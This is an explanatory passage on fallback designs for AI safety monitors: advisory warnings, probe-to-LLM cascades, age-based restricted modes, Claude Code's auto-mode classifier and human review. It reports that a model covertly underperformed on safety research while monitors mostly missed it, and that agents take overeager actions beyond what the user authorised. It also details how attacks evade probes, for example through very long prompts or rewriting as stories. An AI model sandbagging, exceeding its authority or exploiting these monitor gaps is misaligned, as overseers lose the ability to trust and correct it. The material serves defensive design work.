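A monitor can also pass a warning to the language model and let the model answer. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called GuardAdvisor to label each prompt and briefly explain the label. If GuardAdvisor flags a prompt, the system puts the explanation in front of the prompt. It flags prompts for harm, but also for typing errors that could confuse the language model and for questions the language model can't answer honestly, such as a request for live weather data.

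| Classifier | Harmless prompts judged correctly | Harmful prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

GuardAdvisor misjudges about one harmful prompt in seven, so it isn't a better detector than WildGuard overall. But its false alarms are less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. The warnings added 2% to 10% to the total response time, depending on how many prompts were harmful.

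Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the advice. Answers with advice won 63% of comparisons on prompts with errors and 69% on prompts that tested honesty. All of these prompts were harmless, so the results don't show whether a warned model handles harmful requests well. The main evidence that advice reduces refusals is a pair of worked examples.

A warning also leaves the decision to the model, which an attacker may already have misled. Warnings are therefore best suited to borderline requests to a model that usually behaves well. Spotlighting is a simpler kind of warning that applies to every outside document, so it doesn't depend on a detector. In Khan and colleagues' test with six models, spotlighting alone stopped every injected instruction.

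### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe that reads the monitored model's activations takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed them. Designers can run the probe on every conversation and send only uncertain cases to a larger model.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block conversations without further review.

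A monitoring system can rank conversations by probe score, send those closest to the median to a larger model, and average the two scores. In tests, this typically matched the larger model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but no combination beat the strongest monitor in the comparison.

The rule for choosing uncertain cases probably wouldn't work unchanged in practice. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median one would be ordinary and harmless, and the system would send it to the larger model unnecessarily. Designers would need to centre the uncertain range on the decision threshold instead.

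Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks:

score ≤ τ₁: pass

τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the larger model

score ≥ τ₂: flag

Using a probe and sending about 8% of requests on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. Such a cascade can reportedly also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

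Individual results depend heavily on the probe's design. The table gives the share of attacks that three probes and Flash each missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe chosen for the cascade | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
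| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

All three probes learned from short prompts. In a long prompt, averaging the scores of all the tokens hides a short attack. If 100 harmful tokens each score +5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't lower the score.

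In the last column, Flash misses half as many of the rewritten attacks as the probe does, but in a cascade it can help only with attacks that the probe scores as uncertain. Designers could use a separate novelty score to send unfamiliar requests to the larger model even when the probe's score is confident. Checking a small random sample of passed requests would also help them discover attacks that the probe confidently scored as harmless.

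As with the stronger judge for reward models, the larger model also has to be better at the task in question.

Monitors of agents can also miss new kinds of misconduct. When OpenAI replayed a small set of known incidents in which a model had taken unwanted actions, its new monitoring caught considerably more of them than before and missed only ones judged to be minor. But *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's monitors mostly missed a new kind of misconduct, in which a model quietly did worse work on safety research. A fallback runs only when a monitor flags a problem, so the cases they missed would not have triggered one.

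### A restricted mode for uncertain users

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT defaults to a safer experience when OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information. Users predicted to be under 18 get the same experience, which reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. A model makes this prediction from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age.

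OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a cautious default in a widely used product. The default isn't a complete refusal, since the user can still ask about most subjects. Adults placed in the wrong age group can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. The system can make mistakes, though, and its prediction for an account can change.

The burden falls mainly on adults whom the model misjudges. OpenAI accepts that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults in teen mode who see the check as an invasion of privacy. Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions of the system gives error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many adults it restricts or how many teenagers it misses.

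The restricted mode also has to work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media in which some protections worked and others failed. In one, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, but the linked parent's account received no alert. Correctly predicting that the user was a child wouldn't have fixed the missing alert.

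### Claude Code's combination of fallbacks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines several of these fallbacks in its auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an allowlist lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a language model that acts as a classifier.

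The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it runs again on the same input and reasons step by step. The input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow something dangerous.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
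|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Verdict followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The reasoning step sees only the actions that the quick verdict blocked, so it can release actions but can't catch ones that were wrongly allowed. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some actions that should have stayed blocked. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

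The miss rate also depends on the situation. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The account is secondhand, and the scenarios were deliberately constructed, so these figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. They suggest that Anthropic's figures may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of request.

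When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a stricter rule for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

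### People as reviewers

A person can understand context that a classifier lacks, but only if they are paying attention. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89%. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

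The study may underestimate how careful users are, because the testers were in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But the decline during a session is a serious concern for any system that relies on frequent approvals. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, so people may review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

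Large systems also need enough human reviewers. If agents take a million actions a day, almost all of them harmless, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate sends about 10,000 harmless actions to review each day. A person who spends 2.4 minutes on each case can review 200 in an eight-hour day, so the work would take 50 reviewers.

Suppose 100 of the million actions are dangerous and the monitor flags 90 of them. Each reviewer sees about two dangerous actions among some 200 harmless ones. If reviewers caught only 5%, as the tired testers did, they would stop four or five of the 90. Trained reviewers would probably do better, but they would still be looking for rare cases among many false alarms.

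With auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, the company would need only 20 reviewers. But false alarms can rise sharply on unfamiliar inputs. Fomin's probe, for example, flagged 17% of ordinary work emails. At that rate, the company would have 170,000 flagged actions to review each day and would need 850 reviewers. A company with 50 reviewers would have to let most of these actions through, block them or make them wait. Designers should choose one of these as the default in advance, because the queue is most likely to overflow when inputs are unfamiliar.

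### Stopping midway

Blocking the first step of a task usually leaves things as they were, but blocking a later step can leave the task half done. If an agent moving customer records to a new database has deleted the old copy but not finished writing the new one, stopping it could cause the loss that the monitor was meant to prevent. A robot has the same problem when its backup controller takes over in a state that the controller can't recover from.

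Needless stops are likely in long tasks. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If every alarm ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail. Anthropic therefore lets Claude continue after a block, so Claude usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm. But when Claude Code runs without a user present and reaches the limit on blocks, the system ends the process, whatever state the work is in.

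Designers can reduce this risk by making actions reversible. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a blocked command so that it doesn't leave a half-finished change behind, and gives the agent the reason for the block. This works for files in a contained environment, but no system can take back an email that someone has read or a payment that the recipient has spent. The monitor must check those actions before the agent takes them, and before any earlier step that would do damage if the agent stopped there. In the database example, the monitor should review the whole plan before the agent deletes anything, and the agent should keep the old copy until it has checked the new one.
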